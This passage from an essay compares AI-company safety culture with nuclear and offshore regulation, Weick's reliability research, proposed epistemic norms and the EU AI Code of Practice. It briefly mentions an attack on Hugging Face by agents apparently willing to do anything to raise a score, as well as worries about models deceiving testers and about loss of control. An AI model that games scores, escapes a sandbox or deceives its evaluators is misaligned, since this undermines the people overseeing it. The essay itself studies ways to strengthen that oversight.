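Under the rule, a small reactor of 1,000 kilowatts needed a distance of about a third of a mile. A large modern reactor produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat and would need more than 17 miles. Applying the rule requires knowing only that a more powerful reactor holds more radioactive material, not what might go wrong inside it.

Electricity companies wanted plants near their customers, so builders began to rely on containment instead of distance to protect the public. In the early 1950s, they put an experimental reactor at West Milton, New York, inside a steel sphere 225 feet across. A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 3,400 people. The experts it consulted guessed that the yearly chance of a major accident was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The industry built containments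 despite this 10,000-fold disagreement.

This precedent is encouraging for anyone who wants AI developers to act before they can calculate the risk. But the reactor builders knew the physics of what they were containing, and larger reactors still took them by surprise. In the mid-1960s, engineers realised that containment that had been adequate for smaller reactors could fail in a large one because the core could melt through it, so they had to rely much more on emergency cooling.

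The European Union's AI Act has a rule of thumb like Teller's. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In a statement in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the EU's safety code for AI, the experts who led the drafting say the threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. Doubling a reactor's power roughly doubles the short-lived radioactive material it holds, but nobody knows how much danger doubling the training computation adds.

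The American government owned most of the early reactors and had enough empty desert to build them far from people. When companies began building reactors, they gave up much of that safety distance to save money on power lines. An AI company has even less reason to keep its product isolated, because the product is worth little until customers connect it to their email and finances.

### Stories instead of accidents

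Karl Weick's 1987 article *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* offered a different way to learn without accidents. Most organisations learn by trial and error, but an air traffic control centre can't do so safely because an error could crash an aircraft. Weick argued that imagination, simulations, other people's experience and shared stories can partly replace errors. A controller who has heard how a colleague nearly put two aircraft on the same course can learn from the mistake without repeating it. The operators at Three Mile Island could have learned from the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in the same way, but they were never told about it.

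AI companies now have stories too, but listeners can draw opposite lessons from them. The attack on Hugging Face can be told as a story about a badly built sandbox, which leads engineers to repair the sandbox, or about agents that would do anything to raise a score, which leads them to question the training. A company could reduce this problem by recounting the attack hour by hour, including what people saw and why they didn't act, before anyone draws a lesson from it. Staff who disagree about the lesson could then rehearse the same night in a simulation and find out how long they take to answer the alarm.

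Weick also thought that people have to be as varied as the system they run, or they won't notice all the ways it can go wrong. On that view, the disagreement among AI experts is partly an advantage, since a team drawn from one camp would miss the signs that only the other looks for. But he wanted this variety to rest on shared assumptions. *Doing No Harm*, a later framework for hospitals by Vogus, Sutcliffe and Weick, describes safety culture as involving actions that single out the premises that matter for safety. Somebody still has to choose those premises, which is easier for a hospital that wants to stop giving patients the wrong drug than for an AI company.

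### Agreement on how to doubt

People who disagree about the hazards of AI might still agree on what counts as good evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes eight principles for research that claims to make AI safer. Researchers would state their hypotheses before testing them, report failures as well as successes, keep a running list of what they don't know, and match the strength of each claim to the evidence. For any major safety claim, they would also commission at least one hostile replication, in which outsiders repeat the work and try to break the result.

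Navaie aims for the principles to provide auditability, which means outsiders can inspect and contest a claim. The principles don't certify that an AI system is safe. He compares auditability to clinical trials, which can't rule out every side effect but have made claims about medicines more reliable.

Navaie tried some of the ideas on ten published papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent check of its main claim. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and only one person scored it. Navaie calculates that the true share with an independent check could be as high as 28 per cent. Even that would be low for a field where researchers worry about models deceiving their testers.

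In another trial, on eight papers, the scorers agreed well (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Different people can therefore apply the scheme consistently, but nobody has tested whether high-scoring research leads to safer AI.

Both of Field's camps could accept most of these norms, since a sceptic also benefits when someone tries to refute an alarming result. They would still disagree about how strong the evidence must be. Navaie wants stronger evidence where a failure would be more severe or harder to reverse, but someone who thinks catastrophe impossible will see no reason to pay for a hostile replication. One answer is to match the evidence required to the company's claim. A company that says its model could not help to cause a disaster would then need evidence strong enough to support that statement, whatever anyone believes about the odds.

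The norms also cover research rather than the daily running of a company. They would help people judge a paper about a monitor, but they wouldn't make anyone respond when the monitor raises an alarm at night.

### What American regulators ask for

A regulator might require a good culture if one doesn't form by itself, but the two American agencies with the most reason to require one decided against it.

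In its *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says it expects everyone it regulates to maintain a positive safety culture. It lists nine traits, such as a questioning attitude and freedom to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The statement isn't binding, and the NRC did not write the traits for use in inspections. The NRC will monitor what companies do but "will not monitor or trend values".

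In 2013, the offshore industry's safety regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), published a similar statement with nearly the same nine traits in the Federal Register. Many of the companies and groups that commented on the draft asked BSEE not to make culture compulsory, and BSEE agreed that a mandate would be counterproductive. Companies ordered to adopt an attitude tend to produce evidence of it whether or not they hold it, and BSEE was trying to move the industry beyond checklist inspections, according to the National Academies' *Beyond Compliance*.

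The statements differ on what happens when safety conflicts with other goals. The NRC defines safety culture as putting safety above competing goals, while BSEE refers to integrating safety into performance objectives. BSEE adopted that phrase after people complained that its draft seemed to put production first.

Neither agency relied on its safety culture statement alone. A month before BSEE published its statement, it issued a rule requiring every offshore operator to give workers the authority to stop unsafe work. The NRC had already built safety culture into its oversight of reactors in 2006, according to its *Safety Culture Policy Statement* page. So the regulators required certain actions and only hoped for the attitudes behind them. Stop-work authority suits AI too, because a rule can let an engineer pause a training run without requiring her to believe in a particular danger.

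Under both statements, as under the IAEA's definition, people should deal with problems in proportion to their significance. Judging significance requires a theory of the hazard, and two AI experts may disagree about whether a strange test result is significant at all.

### The European measure

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further than the American statements. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter commit to promoting "a healthy risk culture". The code is voluntary, and a company may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance either. But the Commission can now enforce the Act, whereas the NRC cannot enforce its policy statement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed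 the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

Without an agreed theory of the hazard, signatories to the code work from a list. They must consider four dangers and search for others: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under a precautionary principle, they accept that poor data is no reason to ignore a risk. A negotiated list lets staff who disagree about the hazard examine the same dangers, but it can't settle how worried they should be.

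The measure on culture gives seven example indicators. A company could satisfy most of them with documents, but an assessor with enough access could look for evidence that is harder to stage.

| Indicator in the code | On paper | What an assessor could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders explain the safety framework | A message to all staff and a video | Whether ten engineers, asked separately, name the same results that would stop the current training run |
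| Staff can challenge decisions | Time for objections at each launch meeting | How many objections to the last 20 launches changed anything, and who overruled the rest |
| Incentives discourage excessive risk | A separate risk team | Whether anyone lost a bonus or a promotion after delaying a launch |
| Surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns | A high average score | Which teams didn't answer, and what people who have left say |
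| Staff use internal reporting channels | A count of reports | What happened to 20 reports chosen at random |
| Staff hear about whistleblower protection every year | An email with a link | Whether a new contractor can find out whom to call |
| The company doesn't retaliate | A written policy | How people who reported problems have fared since, compared with their colleagues |

Some of the paper evidence is useful, since people can't use a reporting channel they have never heard of. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also expects signatories to have internal challenges to decisions, and those leave a record. The other parts of the code may improve the culture more than the measure named after it. A signatory can meet its duty to define responsibilities by putting an executive who doesn't run research or products in charge of monitoring risk. It must also give the people responsible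 for risk enough staff, money and computing power.

Retaliation is the hardest item to judge, as the dismissals of OpenAI's safety staff showed. An assessor would need personnel files and several years of cases.

With management's consent, an assessor could also run a small test by placing a harmless but suspicious entry in a model's activity log and timing how long somebody takes to ask about it. If two people see it and each assumes the other has dealt with it, she will have learned more than she would from a survey.

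These observations show whether staff speak up and whether anyone listens, but not whether staff are watching for the right hazards. Fukushima's operators might have done well on most of them. To find out what a company thinks the hazard is, an assessor could ask 20 people from different teams to write down, separately, the first three signs that a model was getting out of control. If the lists have little in common, the company has no hazard theory, even if there is one in its written framework.
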